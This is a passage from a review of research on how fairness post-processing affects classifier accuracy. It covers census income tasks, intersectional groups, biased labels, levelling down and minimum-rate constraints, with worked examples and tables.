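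Group size probably explains part of the difference, although Ding and colleagues did not test this. Suppose the disparity between white and Black residents is 0.20 in two states and *f* is 1 in both. The formula gives a loss of 0.08 points if 2% of the residents compared are Black, and 0.91 points if 35% are. Differences in local incomes would add to the variation by changing the base rates and the number of people near the $50,000 cut-off.

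They also compared one national model with separate models for each state, adding up the state results for the whole country.

| Approach | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy change (points) | White minus Black share of positive predictions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national model | 81.7% | 79.2% | −2.5 | 0.177 and 0.003 |
| A model for each state | 82.8% | 80.2% | −2.6 | 0.169 and −0.006 |

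The state models were more accurate after post-processing, but they had the same advantage before it. Working state by state improved the base models but barely changed how much accuracy was lost in post-processing.

A loss of 2.5 points is also more than the best thresholds should cause. Among Black and white people in the US, about one in seven is Black. If the test covers only these two groups, lowering the threshold for Black people until the gap closes would change about 2.5% of all predictions. Accuracy would fall by 2.5 points only if every change were a mistake. If 40% were corrections, the loss would be 0.5 points. Some of the reported loss, nationally and perhaps in individual states, may therefore come from how the thresholds were chosen.

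Thresholds that achieve demographic parity in one state may not achieve it in another. When Ding and colleagues applied a model post-processed for one state to the other 49, its accuracy and demographic parity difference varied widely, and it often no longer satisfied parity. Time had much less effect. A model trained and post-processed on national data from 2014 was slightly less accurate by 2018, but its demographic parity difference hardly changed.

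Later studies have looked more at moving classifiers between states than at why the loss differs among states. *Domain Adaptive Decision Trees* (2023) adapts decision trees to a state with no labeled data, using the ACS public health insurance task, and tests how this affects a post-processing method. Accuracy rose when the relationship between features and labels was the same in both states. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) trained income models on 80,000 Californians and tested them in 11 other states, where between 68% and 95% of residents were white. A training method designed for stability kept the equalized odds difference closest to its target across those states. Because this is not a post-processing method, the result supports Ding and colleagues' warning about transfer but not their estimate of the loss.

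One recent result suggests that some effects are stable across datasets. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) studies a system that predicts incomes and then makes decisions under a fairness constraint. Because of prediction errors, 34.4% of the true disparity remained under the constraint in California and 35.7% in Texas, even though the smaller group was 7.1% as large as the larger one in California and 11.8% as large in Texas. But the study compares only two states and measures remaining disparity, which can be similar where accuracy loss differs.

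### Intersectional groups

Groups defined by two or more attributes at once, such as Black women, can face a disparity that disappears when each attribute is examined separately. Suppose four equally large groups have these shares of positive predictions:

| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Black | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Average | 30% | 30% | 30% |

There is no disparity by race or by sex, so enforcing parity on either attribute doesn't reduce accuracy. When *f* is 1, parity among all four groups requires moving every threshold by 0.10, which lowers accuracy by 1 point. Splitting groups further can never reduce the variance between them, so under the approximation above, intersectional parity reduces accuracy at least as much as parity on one attribute.

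The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of attributes. Five attributes with two values each give 32 combinations, and many will contain few people. For this reason, *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) argues that it is not enough to treat each combination as a group and apply an ordinary fairness method.

When groups are small, disparities can appear by chance. Suppose a test set has 161 people in each group, half with a positive label, and the actual true positive rate is 0.70 in every group. Each group's measured rate has a standard error of about 0.05. The expected gap between the highest and lowest measured rates is about 0.06 with two groups, 0.13 with six and 0.17 with twelve. A method could therefore reduce accuracy to remove a disparity that does not exist.

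*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) tested this problem on four ACS tasks with race, sex and combinations of the two. Each test set had about a dozen combinations large enough to measure, with a median size of 161 people. The main experiments used logistic regression and covered 28 ways of dividing the data by year or state, each with five random seeds. One method post-processed the classifier with group-specific thresholds for equalized odds.

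Tomar looked at cases where a method had reduced a gap by race or by sex by at least 1 percentage point. In 94.2% of these cases for equalized odds post-processing, either the corresponding gap between intersectional groups grew by at least 1 point or the accuracy of the worst-off of these groups fell by at least half a point.

That figure is less alarming than it looks. Two models trained with different seeds and data samples, but no fairness method, met the same definition 55.0% of the time. Equalized odds post-processing also lowered overall accuracy by 13.3 points, and a drop that large will nearly always lower the worst-off group's accuracy too. Only 256 cases (1.7%) kept accuracy within 1 point of the base model's, and 61.7% of those met the definition (95% confidence interval 53.5% to 70.1%), which is not clearly higher than the 55.0% baseline.

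The constraint cannot account for all of the 13.3-point drop in accuracy if the thresholds were chosen to maximize accuracy. A constant prediction satisfies equalized odds exactly, so the constraint should not push accuracy below that of the best constant prediction. On Ding and colleagues' national data, logistic regression beats a constant prediction by 14.0 points on income, 5.4 on public health insurance, 0.1 on address and 17.6 on employment, or 9.3 on average. If Tomar's models were about as accurate and the four tasks count equally, roughly 4 points of the drop must have another cause. The thresholds were probably chosen to maximize something other than accuracy, since balanced accuracy fell by only 5.7 points.

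Tomar found one intersectional effect that chance does not explain. A different group became the worst off in 73.4% of the cases flagged for equalized odds post-processing, compared with 58.4% for pairs of ordinary models. An organization that checks only the group that was worst off before the correction could therefore overlook the group that is worst off afterward.

Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) tested combinations of pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing in *FairSelect*, on groups defined by race and gender. One of their post-processing methods gives each group the threshold that maximizes the difference between its true and false positive rates, and therefore its balanced accuracy. On artificial clinical datasets, each built to contain a particular kind of bias, methods aimed at that bias generally reduced it. Combining methods reduced disparity further, with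 a modest loss of performance.

The results were much less consistent on real records of patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, where the task was to predict strokes within two years. Some combinations improved both fairness and performance, while others had no effect or made them worse. In the artificial data, the researchers knew which bias they had introduced and could choose a method to match. A hospital must first find the cause of a disparity, often with only a few patients in the groups that matter most.

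## When does accuracy rise?

When accuracy rises after post-processing, the fairness constraint is rarely the cause. The base model may have been wrong about one group, or the study may have measured something other than accuracy. The recorded labels may also be biased, in which case accuracy can fall when measured against them but rise when measured against better labels. Chance can also produce a small gain, and probably explains the one Narla found on COMPAS.

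### A base model that is wrong about one group

Suppose a lender's model scores group A accurately but scores group B 0.10 too low, so 55% of B's members with a score of 0.45 repay. The groups are the same size, and each 0.01-wide interval of scores near the threshold contains 1% of each group. The demographic parity difference is 0.20 in favor of A.

Lowering B's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 gives positive predictions to another 10% of B. On average, 55% of these people repay, so for every 1,000 members of B, 55 predictions become right and 45 become wrong. Accuracy rises by 1 percentage point in B and by half a point overall, and the gap between the groups halves.

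| Thresholds for A and B | Demographic parity difference | Accuracy change from the base model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 (base model) | 0.20 | – |
| 0.50 and 0.40 (most accurate) | 0.10 | +0.50 |
| 0.55 and 0.35 (exact parity) | 0 | +0.25 |

Correcting B's threshold raised accuracy by half a point, and the parity constraint then lowered it by a quarter of a point. A study that compared only the first and last rows would report that parity removed the whole disparity and raised accuracy by a quarter of a point.

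The lender could have gained the full half point without any fairness method. It could use validation data to choose the threshold for each group that maximizes accuracy, as Cruz and Hardt do when they "unprocess" a model, or recalibrate B's scores. Both methods require knowing each applicant's group, but so do group-specific thresholds for fairness.

In this example, the threshold change that raises accuracy also happens to bring the groups closer to parity. If B's scores were 0.10 too high, the most accurate threshold for B would be 0.6, and using it would widen the gap to 0.30. In that case, enforcing exact parity would lower accuracy by 1.75 points from the base model, compared with 1 point if the scores were right.

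Gains of this kind are usually small. With the same spread of scores, correcting an error of 0.05 raises accuracy within the group by a quarter of a percentage point. If the group makes up a tenth of the population, correcting an error of 0.10 raises overall accuracy by a tenth of a point. On most benchmark test sets, a gain that small could not be detected.

### Fairness for free?

The best-known evidence of accuracy gains comes from in-processing methods, which are applied during training, rather than from post-processing. In *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?*, Islam, Pan and Foulds (2021) trained neural network classifiers with two such methods. One penalizes differences in predictions between intersectional groups. The other, adversarial debiasing, trains a second network to infer the sensitive attributes from the classifier's predictions and penalizes the classifier when the second network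 succeeds.

For each dataset, they trained 96 ordinary networks with different settings and kept the one that was most accurate on development data. They then trained 960 networks with each fairness method, combining the same 96 settings with ten strengths of the fairness term, and kept the fairest one that was at least as accurate as the ordinary network. The table gives test results for adversarial debiasing. The fourth dataset contains health records of about 171,000 patients.

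| Dataset | Test records (approx.) | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarial | Demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1,440 | 68.8% | 69.4% | Race: 0.145 → 0.026 |
| Adult | 16,280 | 85.4% | 85.6% | Sex: 0.184 → 0.149 |
| Bank Marketing | 8,240 | 89.7% | 89.7% | Age: 0.010 → 0.008 |
| Heritage Health | 17,100 | 86.0% | 86.4% | Age: 0.397 → 0.389 |

The gain on COMPAS amounts to about nine more people classified correctly. If the two networks disagreed on only 5% of the test records, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.2 points on COMPAS and 0.3 points on Adult and the health data. Only the health gain exceeds its margin, and separately trained networks may well disagree on more than 5% of records, which would widen the margins. Disparity by age hardly changed on the health data.

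Islam and colleagues also tried ten times as many fair networks as ordinary ones. When they kept the best ordinary settings and varied only the strength of the fairness term, a single network on COMPAS met their criteria on most fairness measures, and none did on Adult or Bank Marketing. A more even test would try 960 settings for the ordinary network too.

Islam and colleagues suggest that fairness terms improve accuracy by reducing overfitting, which is when a model learns quirks of its training data that don't carry over to new people. In a follow-up on COMPAS, as the networks grew, ordinary networks were more accurate than the fair ones on the training data but less accurate on the test data. That supports the explanation, but they had switched off dropout and weight penalties, the usual forms of regularization (methods for reducing overfitting). In *Fair Bayesian Optimization* (2020),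 Perrone, Donini and colleagues found that stronger regularization tends to go with less biased models, so ordinary tuning can bring some of the same benefit.

So this accuracy gain also comes from repairing a flawed base model. Such a repair may also explain the high test accuracy of some fairness-trained models in Cruz and Hardt's experiment. Group-specific thresholds can't make this repair because they don't change the ranking within each group.

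The stronger result in Islam and colleagues' table is that disparity on COMPAS falls substantially with no measurable loss of accuracy. They point out that models with the same number of errors can make them on different people, so a developer can pick the fairest of several equally accurate models. Choosing this way can reduce disparity without lowering accuracy, but it doesn't raise accuracy.

### A measure that rises while accuracy falls

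Switching a prediction from negative to positive can raise other measures even when it lowers accuracy. The table uses the base rates given earlier and the F1 scores of Islam and colleagues' ordinary networks (0.665 on Adult and 0.288 on Bank Marketing).

| Measure | The change raises it if the chance of a positive label exceeds | Adult | Bank Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | One half | 0.50 | 0.50 |
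| F1 | Half the current F1 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Balanced accuracy | The base rate | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| True positive rate (recall) | Zero | 0 | 0 |

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 250 have a positive label. The base model correctly identifies 150 of them and makes 50 false positives, so its accuracy is 85%. Post-processing then changes the predictions for 50 members of the disadvantaged group from negative to positive. Each has a 40% chance of a positive label, so 20 of these predictions become right and 30 become wrong. Accuracy falls to 84%, but balanced accuracy rises from 76.7% to 78.7%, F1 from 0.667 to 0.680 and the true positive rate from 60% to 68%.

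The result depends on which group's predictions the method changes. If it instead narrows the gap by rejecting 50 members of the favored group, each with a 60% chance of a positive label, accuracy again falls by 1 point, but the true positive rate falls by 12 points and balanced accuracy by 4.7.

Reject option classification ranks well on balanced accuracy but poorly on accuracy. The contrast is milder for the network with the intersectional penalty in Islam and colleagues' tests on Bank Marketing, where F1 rose from 0.288 to 0.312 and accuracy stayed at 89.7%.

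Such a gain matters if the measure reflects how bad each kind of error is. Balanced accuracy treats a missed positive as about 3 times as bad as a false positive on Adult, and about 7.5 times as bad on Bank Marketing. A bank may well think one extra sale is worth seven wasted phone calls, but it could get much the same gain by lowering the threshold for everyone.

### Biased labels: Blum and Stangl's argument

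Recorded labels can be biased against a group. For example, a widely used US health algorithm predicted patients' medical costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same risk score. A model that predicts such labels accurately can still be wrong about who is ill.

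*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows that a fairness constraint can raise accuracy on the true labels when the training labels are biased against one group. In its model, the best possible classifier gives positive predictions to the same share of groups A and B and is wrong equally often in both, so the true base rates are equal. The training labels are accurate for A, but they mark some truly positive members of B as negative, regardless of those people's features.

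In an invented example, group A has 3,000 people and group B has 1,000. A feature divides each group in half, and the true label is positive for 80% of the stronger half and 20% of the weaker half. The best classifier accepts the stronger half of each group and is right 80% of the time.

If the records mislabel half of B's true positives, the recorded share of positives in B drops to 40% in the stronger half and 10% in the weaker half. A model trained on these records gives everyone in B a score below 0.5, so it rejects the whole group. A threshold of 0.25 for B would restore the best classifier.

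| Threshold for B | Accuracy in B, recorded labels | Accuracy in B, true labels | Overall accuracy, recorded labels | Overall accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | 50% | 78.75% | 72.5% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 80% | 76.25% | 80.0% |

On the records, the lower threshold costs 2.5 points of overall accuracy. On the true labels, it gains 7.5.

Equal opportunity leads to this threshold without access to the true labels. The mislabeling does not depend on the features, so 80% of B's remaining recorded positives are still in the stronger half, the same as in A. The best classifier therefore has equal true positive rates even on the faulty records. Under equal opportunity, rejecting everyone in B would require rejecting everyone in A too, which would add 900 recorded errors in A and remove 100 in B.

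For mislabeling alone, Blum and Stangl's condition for success is:

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*((1 − *η*)(1 − 2*ν*) − *η*) > 0

Here *r* is B's share of the population, *η* is the best classifier's error rate, and *ν* is the share of B's true positives that the records mislabel. In the example these are 0.25, 0.2 and 0.5, and the left side is 0.40. The condition is easier to meet when B is small, because most of the records then belong to A and are accurate. If B is at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier's error rate is below one third, the condition holds for any *ν* below 1.

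They also consider missing records, for instance when some of B's positives never enter the data. The next table shows which approaches recover the best classifier if conditions like the one above hold.

| Approach | B's positives missing | B's positives mislabeled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Yes | No | No |
| Demographic parity | No | Yes | No |
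| Giving B's recorded positives more weight in training | Yes | Yes | No |

Equalized odds fails under mislabeling because correct predictions for B's mislabeled positives count as false positives. In the example, the best classifier has a recorded false positive rate of 0.20 in A and 0.40 in B, so the constraint rules it out.

The "yes" for demographic parity differs from the view of Blum and Stangl, who count demographic parity as inadequate in every case. They are right about missing records. If half of B's positives are missing and the classifier is otherwise perfect, it accepts half of A but only a third of the people from B in the data, so parity would force it to accept too many people. But mislabeling removes nobody from the data, so the best classifier still accepts the same share of each group. In the invented case, demographic parity gives the same threshold as equal opportunity.

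The proof covers constrained training with unlimited data. Group-specific thresholds do equally well in the example because the mislabeling leaves the ranking within B intact. If the mislabeling affected only, say, women who had taken a career break, they would not do as well, because the ranking itself would be wrong and changing the thresholds could not fix it.

The most important assumption is that the best classifier already satisfies the constraint. Blum and Stangl defend the assumption of equal base rates by citing evidence that, for some alleged crimes, groups offend at similar rates but are arrested at very different rates. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the theorem to any data distribution and any class of models, but still requires the most accurate classifier to be fair.

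### Which biases can a constraint undo?

*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) examines what can be inferred from biased records about an underlying fair world. It compares label bias with selection bias, where the data over- or underrepresent some people. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal may be an example of selection bias, because the data behind a fraud model relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have reported foreigners more readily.

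If label bias or selection bias depends only on a person's group and true label, correcting for it amounts to moving each group's threshold, which is what post-processing does. This is because, within each group, label bias makes the recorded chance of a positive label a linear function of the true chance, and selection bias multiplies the true odds by a constant.

Knowing how far to move it is difficult. Favier and colleagues prove that if the records are consistent with equal base rates and label bias, they are consistent with many different amounts of bias. In one of their invented datasets, the base rate shared by men and women could be anywhere from one third to two thirds.

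The records can sometimes rule out an explanation. In another invented dataset, nearly all men with a doctorate have a positive label, and nearly none with only a bachelor's degree do. Label bias would have made those rates less extreme, so the men's recorded base rate of 71% must be correct. Two thirds of women with a doctorate have a positive label, so label bias can have hidden at most a third of women's true positives. The women's true base rate is therefore at most 41%, and label bias alone can't explain the gap between men's and women's recorded base rates. However, this test needs exact probabilities, and real data provide only estimates.

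Favier and colleagues also show that demographic parity suits label bias but can overcorrect under selection bias, as in the case with missing records. This explains the results of a 2019 experiment by Wick and colleagues, who generated fair data, added increasing amounts of each bias, and measured F1 on both the biased and the fair labels. Under label bias, models trained to be fair did better on the fair labels than an ordinary model. Under selection bias they did not, except for one whose disparity was measured on unbiased, unlabeled records. Dutta and colleagues similarly argued in 2020 that performance on an idealized, unbiased distribution matters more than performance on biased data, and they devised a way to construct such a distribution.

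Favier and colleagues' own simulations, averaged over ten repetitions, gave a similar result for adversarial debiasing, which did best under label bias and poorly under selection bias. Reweighing, which in theory suits selection bias, did worse than they expected. Neither they nor Wick and colleagues tested group-specific thresholds.

### Tests with two sets of labels

Researchers choose the bias in simulations, which makes it easier for a fairness intervention to succeed. Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, therefore built a dataset of real students with two labels each. One label records whether the student succeeded at school, and the other records a guess by people who saw some of the student's details. Their earlier demonstration paper, *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (2022), reports that the guesses were biased against men.

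In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used these data to compare fairness methods, including Cruz and Hardt's group-specific thresholds. They trained small neural networks on the guesses and tested them on both the guesses and the actual outcomes, with sex and parents' education as the sensitive attributes. As disparity shrank, accuracy fell when measured against the guesses but rose when measured against the outcomes. Methods that looked better on the guesses tended to do worse on the outcomes, so a ranking based on biased labels could mislead a developer.

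This is the most direct evidence that a fairness method can raise accuracy on better labels, but it gives little information about how much accuracy post-processing gains. Defrance and colleagues plot the results as curves and draw their conclusion about the methods in general. The dataset also has only 856 students. If a test set contains a fifth of them and a method changes 10% of predictions, the margin of error for the change in accuracy is nearly 5 percentage points on a single split. Averaging over their five splits could reduce it to about 2.

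The paper treats the ACS census data as free of label bias. On the public health insurance task, the thresholds that met the required limits on disparity gave an accuracy of 78.3% to 78.8%, compared with 78.8% for the unadjusted model. Because there is no better label that could reverse the result, any loss of accuracy on this data is real.

Researchers are now building broader tests. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) add controlled amounts of label and selection bias to real datasets that show little discrimination, so the original records can serve as the fair world. Jackson, Groth and Harmouch note in *Fault Lines*, a benchmark on label quality, that earlier work mostly examined random errors. Such errors are a poor guide to accuracy gains, because the argument for a gain depends on errors that affect one group more than others.

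### Can anyone check the gain?

One objection is that better labels are rare. *Don't Throw it Away! (2022)* points out that the true label often can't be measured at all, as when grades stand in for academic potential. Anyone can then respond to a measured loss of accuracy by claiming that accuracy rose on the true labels, and no one can check the claim.

The records in the invented case with 4,000 people fit two possibilities equally well. If half of B's positives are mislabeled, a threshold of 0.25 for B raises true accuracy by 7.5 points. If the records are right and only 25% of B are positive, the same threshold lowers true accuracy by 2.5 points. We could not tell which is true, however much data of the same kind we collected.

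The objection applies equally to losses. If the labels can't be trusted, a measured fall in accuracy is no better established than a claimed rise. This is a reason to be uncertain whether accuracy rose or fell, not to presume that it rose.

We can calculate how much label bias a gain in accuracy would require. If a share *m* of a group's true positives are wrongly recorded as negatives, a person with a chance *s* of being recorded as positive has a chance *s* / (1 − *m*) of truly being positive. A positive prediction is then more likely to be correct than a negative one once *m* exceeds 1 − 2*s*. When *s* is 0.45, the records would have to miss more than 10% of true positives. The threshold rises to 20% when *s* is 0.40 and 50% when it is 0.25. A lender or a hospital can often judge whether bias of that size is plausible.

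An organization can also collect better labels for a random sample of the people whose predictions changed. If post-processing changed 5% of predictions, carefully relabeling 400 of those people would be enough to estimate the accuracy change to within about half a percentage point. A lender that lowers its threshold for loans gets some of these labels without relabeling, because it soon learns whether the newly accepted applicants repay.

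Neither reply helps when the complaint is that the world is unfair, rather than that the records are wrong. A survey may report a woman's income correctly even though discrimination lowered it. No one can collect data on what she would have earned in a fair world, so a claim of higher accuracy in predicting that income depends entirely on assumptions about what such a world would be like.

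## Who gains and who loses when overall accuracy barely moves?

Suppose a lender scores 1,000 people in each of two groups and classifies 80% of them correctly. It approves 30% of group A and 20% of group B at a threshold of 0.5. The scores are accurate, and each 0.01-wide interval near the threshold contains 1% of each group.

| Thresholds for A and B | Approved in A | Approved in B | Demographic parity difference | Accuracy |
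|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 (base model) | 300 | 200 | 0.10 | 80.0% |
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 79.5% |
| 0.50 and 0.40 | 300 | 300 | 0 | 79.5% |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 250 | 250 | 0 | 79.75% |
| 0.50 and 0.45 | 300 | 250 | 0.05 | 79.9% |

Raising only A's threshold gives the same accuracy and the same disparity as lowering only B's. But raising A's threshold denies loans to 100 more people in A, 55 of whom would have repaid, and does nothing for B. Lowering B's threshold gives loans to 100 more people in B, 45 of whom will repay.

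The same contrast appears in real data. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (Krco, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) compared reject option classification with LFR, a pre-processing method that re-encodes the training data to hide the sensitive attribute. For COMPAS, a positive prediction here means no rearrest.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Positive predictions, favored group | Positive predictions, other group |
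|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, base model | 84.5% | Men 27.9% | Women 8.8% |
| Adult, reject option | 82.3% | Men 9.3% | Women 8.8% |
| Adult, LFR | 81.7% | Men 17.4% | Women 17.9% |
| COMPAS, base model | 73.9% | White 74.3% | Black 39.7% |
| COMPAS, reject option | 69.8% | White 41.9% | Black 39.7% |
| COMPAS, LFR | 70.0% | White 54.5% | Black 60.3% |

On Adult, LFR and reject option classification both reduced the gap to about half a percentage point, but only LFR increased the share of women who received positive predictions. Reject option classification left the shares for women and Black defendants exactly unchanged, so this version apparently only took positive predictions away from the advantaged groups. The standard version also gives positive predictions to the disadvantaged group, so it would look less harsh.

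### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term "levelling down" for reaching equality by making a group worse off when this isn't necessary to help anyone else. In their example, a cancer-screening model misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital can flag more Black patients with borderline scores, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains, the hospital can also stop flagging some white patients. This second change narrows the gap, but it finds no more cancers in Black patients and misses more in white patients.

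They argue that levelling down follows from the usual goal of maximizing accuracy under an equality constraint. A model satisfies demographic parity if it approves the same share of each group, whether that is everyone, no one or anything in between, so the share chosen is the one that gives the highest accuracy. Changing borderline predictions loses the least accuracy, and both groups have some. In the lender's case, moving both thresholds lowers accuracy by a quarter of a point, half as much as moving only one. The most accurate way to reach parity therefore takes 50 loans away from A.

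Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from the Fairlearn and AIF360 toolkits, using an in-processing method on Adult and a pre-processing method on German Credit. In each test, the gap between groups shrank both because the favored group's rate fell and because the other group's rose. This is milder than making everyone worse off, and neither test used post-processing. By contrast, the coin flips that exact equalized odds can require worsen one group's predictions without improving the other's.

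The criticism is strongest where one person's benefit does not use up another's, as with a correct diagnosis. When a program has a fixed number of places, one person can gain a place only if another loses one. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that taking away an unjustified, entrenched advantage can be legitimate. They also distinguish between motives, since Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them, while Benton County, Oregon, temporarily stopped issuing all marriage licenses to support same-sex couples.

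### What happens to each group on tabular data

Research on images has found fairness methods that lower performance for every group. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect on tabular data. They tested eight methods on 32 combinations of dataset, sensitive attribute and base model, with 20 runs each. The favored group's share of positive predictions fell significantly in 52% of the 256 cases and rose in 7%. The disadvantaged group's share rose in 64% and fell in 3%. They call this pattern zero-sum.

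The averages for equalized odds post-processing are less reassuring. The last row of the table follows from the two rates above it.

| Average over 32 tasks | Favored group, before → after | Disadvantaged group, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive predictions | 48.9% → 46.5% | 34.8% → 39.2% |
| True positive rate | 70.4% → 66.0% | 60.5% → 63.1% |
| False positive rate | 33.4% → 32.3% | 22.9% → 28.7% |
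| Balanced accuracy | 68.5% → 66.9% | 68.8% → 67.2% |

Positive predictions moved from the advantaged group to the disadvantaged group, but balanced accuracy fell by about 1.6 points in both. In the disadvantaged group, the false positive rate rose more than twice as much as the true positive rate. Whether this counts as levelling down depends on whether a false positive benefits the person who gets it. Chen and colleagues treat it as a benefit because the positive label is the favorable one. That makes sense for a defendant who goes free, but a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than if they had been refused the loan.

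### Minimum rates instead of equal rates

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring every group to reach a minimum rate, such as a minimum share of approvals or a minimum true positive rate. Lowering the favored group's rate does not help meet such a requirement, so there is no reason to do it. In the lender's example, a minimum approval rate of 25% gives the last row of the table. B gets as many loans as under the most accurate form of parity, A loses none, and accuracy falls by an eighth of a point instead of a quarter, but a gap of 0.05 remains.

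They tested this on Adult with group-specific thresholds. As the minimum increased, the share of women who received positive predictions rose until it matched the share of men, and then both rose together. Reaching full parity this way lowered accuracy more than ordinary parity did, but raising the women's share only to its level under ordinary parity lowered accuracy less. They measured these results on the same data they used to set the thresholds.

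In the same 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues left the favored group's predictions alone and lowered the other group's threshold until the approval rates matched. Accuracy was significantly lower than with MirrorFair, a method that adjusts both groups, in 24 of 32 tasks and higher in none. When they applied MirrorFair to the disadvantaged group alone, accuracy was about the same as with the full method in 28 tasks, but the demographic parity difference was larger in 16 and smaller in one. This one-sided version would count as a failure in a study that ranks methods by that difference, although the disadvantaged group did as well as with the full method and the favored group did better.

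Minimum rates are not always practical because they usually increase the total number of positive predictions. The lender would make 550 loans instead of 500, or 600 for full parity. A hospital would need more scans, and a program with 500 places could not use the approach without more money. Someone also has to choose the minimum, since no formula can determine what it should be.

### The student early-warning system

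Colleges buy software that predicts which new students will fail to finish their programs, so advisors can contact them early. *Fairness Theatre* studied one such system using student records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. The researchers could not test the vendor's model, so they built a replica and treated it as closed. They applied six post-processing methods and measured the results on 42,138 students.

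A positive prediction here means the model predicts that the student will succeed, so no advisor gets in touch. A false positive is a struggling student who never appears on an advisor's list. A false negative is a student who would have succeeded anyway and takes up an advisor's time.

One of the six methods identifies predictions that seem to depend on group membership. It trains a separate model on the college's data to estimate how each student's prediction would change if the student belonged to another group. It then corrects these predictions, but only in the smallest group, which it treats as the disadvantaged one.

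For gender, the smallest group was the 42 students whose gender was missing or recorded as something other than female or male. None of them met the criteria for a correction, so the method changed no predictions. It could not have corrected predictions for women or men, even though the model missed 56% of struggling women and 41% of struggling men.

For residency, the smaller group was international students, and all 706 changes nominally favored them by switching their predicted outcome to success. Before the changes, the model already predicted success for a larger share of international than domestic students. The table also shows reject option classification, which the researchers ran twice, treating each group in turn as disadvantaged.

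| Method | Domestic: predicted to succeed | Domestic: false positive rate | International: predicted to succeed | International: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 75.6% | 43.8% | 91.6% | 56.3% |
| Correction of the smallest group | 75.6% | 43.8% | 95.6% | 77.3% |
| Reject option, favoring international | 71.3% | 38.4% | 92.1% | 58.2% |
| Reject option, favoring domestic | 79.4% | 49.9% | 88.1% | 46.2% |

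The published rates imply that about 580 of the 706 changes took a struggling student off the list, and about 125 removed someone who didn't need help. The number of international students on the list fell by almost half. Overall accuracy must have fallen by about 1.1 percentage points, more than the half-point limit the paper gives for this method. Even so, it would be hard to infer from a 1.1-point loss that the share of struggling international students the system missed rose from 56% to 77%.

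*Fairness Theatre* describes international students as already advantaged because the model predicted success for more of them. But if the purpose is to offer help, the model served them worse from the start. Treating domestic students as disadvantaged happened to bring the two groups' false positive rates close together, by missing fewer international students and more domestic ones. The method that had changed 706 predictions changed none when the researchers made the same switch.

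Another of the six methods produced levelling down in its strict sense. It nearly closed the gap in true positive rates between women and men, from 3.5 points to 0.3, by predicting success for almost everyone, much as parity in Narla's loan data came with far more predicted defaults for every group. The false positive rate rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men. Accuracy fell from about 84% to 79%, though the method would look successful to someone who checked only the gap.

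The exact rates may not apply to the vendor's system, since nobody could check how closely the replica matches it. The rule that the smallest group is the disadvantaged one comes from the researchers' adaptation of the method. Still, a college that received only the corrected predictions would have struggled to notice the mistake.

### The same scores, different people

Krco and colleagues adjusted several methods to reach similar accuracy and disparity on five datasets, then compared the people whose predictions each method had changed. Of everyone affected by at least one method, fewer than 9% were affected by all of them.

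That figure exaggerates the disagreement on some datasets. Of the people affected by any method, the share affected by all of them can't exceed the smallest number of changes divided by the largest. On the Taiwanese credit-card data, one method changed 0.4% of predictions and another changed 18.4%, so the overlap couldn't have exceeded about 2%. On Adult the limit is about 45%, so an overlap below 9% there does reflect methods changing predictions for different people.

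They also repeated each method ten times. The table gives the results for demographic parity on Adult.

| Method | Accuracy change (points) | Predictions changed, average | Predictions changed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject option (post-processing) | −2.2 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Group-specific thresholds (post-processing) | – | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| Adversarial debiasing (in-processing) | −1.3 | 11.6% | 4.2% |
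| LFR (pre-processing) | −2.8 | 11.7% | 2.4% |
| Exponentiated gradient (in-processing) | −7.4 | 18.9% | 0.1% |

Post-processing changed decisions for nearly the same people every time, partly because the base model stayed the same. This consistency helps anyone who has to explain a decision. The methods also differ considerably in accuracy, and exponentiated gradient is far less accurate than the rest.

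Adversarial debiasing lowered accuracy by 1.3 points but changed 11.6% of predictions. About 5% of people went from a wrong prediction to a right one, and about 6% went the other way. Krco and colleagues therefore suggest reporting how many predictions changed and in which direction, each group's resulting rate of positive predictions, who was affected, and whether disparities remain in smaller subgroups. On the Adult dataset, most methods brought women's and men's rates close together overall, but among people under about 26, one sex still got positive predictions less than half as often as the other.

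Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly criticize studies that publish only the gap between groups, because a gap can close when one group does better or when the other does worse. Four counts for each group would supply most of the missing information: correct changes to a positive prediction, incorrect changes to a positive prediction, and the same two counts for changes to a negative prediction. For international students in the early-warning study, these would be roughly 125, 580, 0 and 0. Readers can calculate the accuracy change from these counts, but different sets of counts can produce the same accuracy change.
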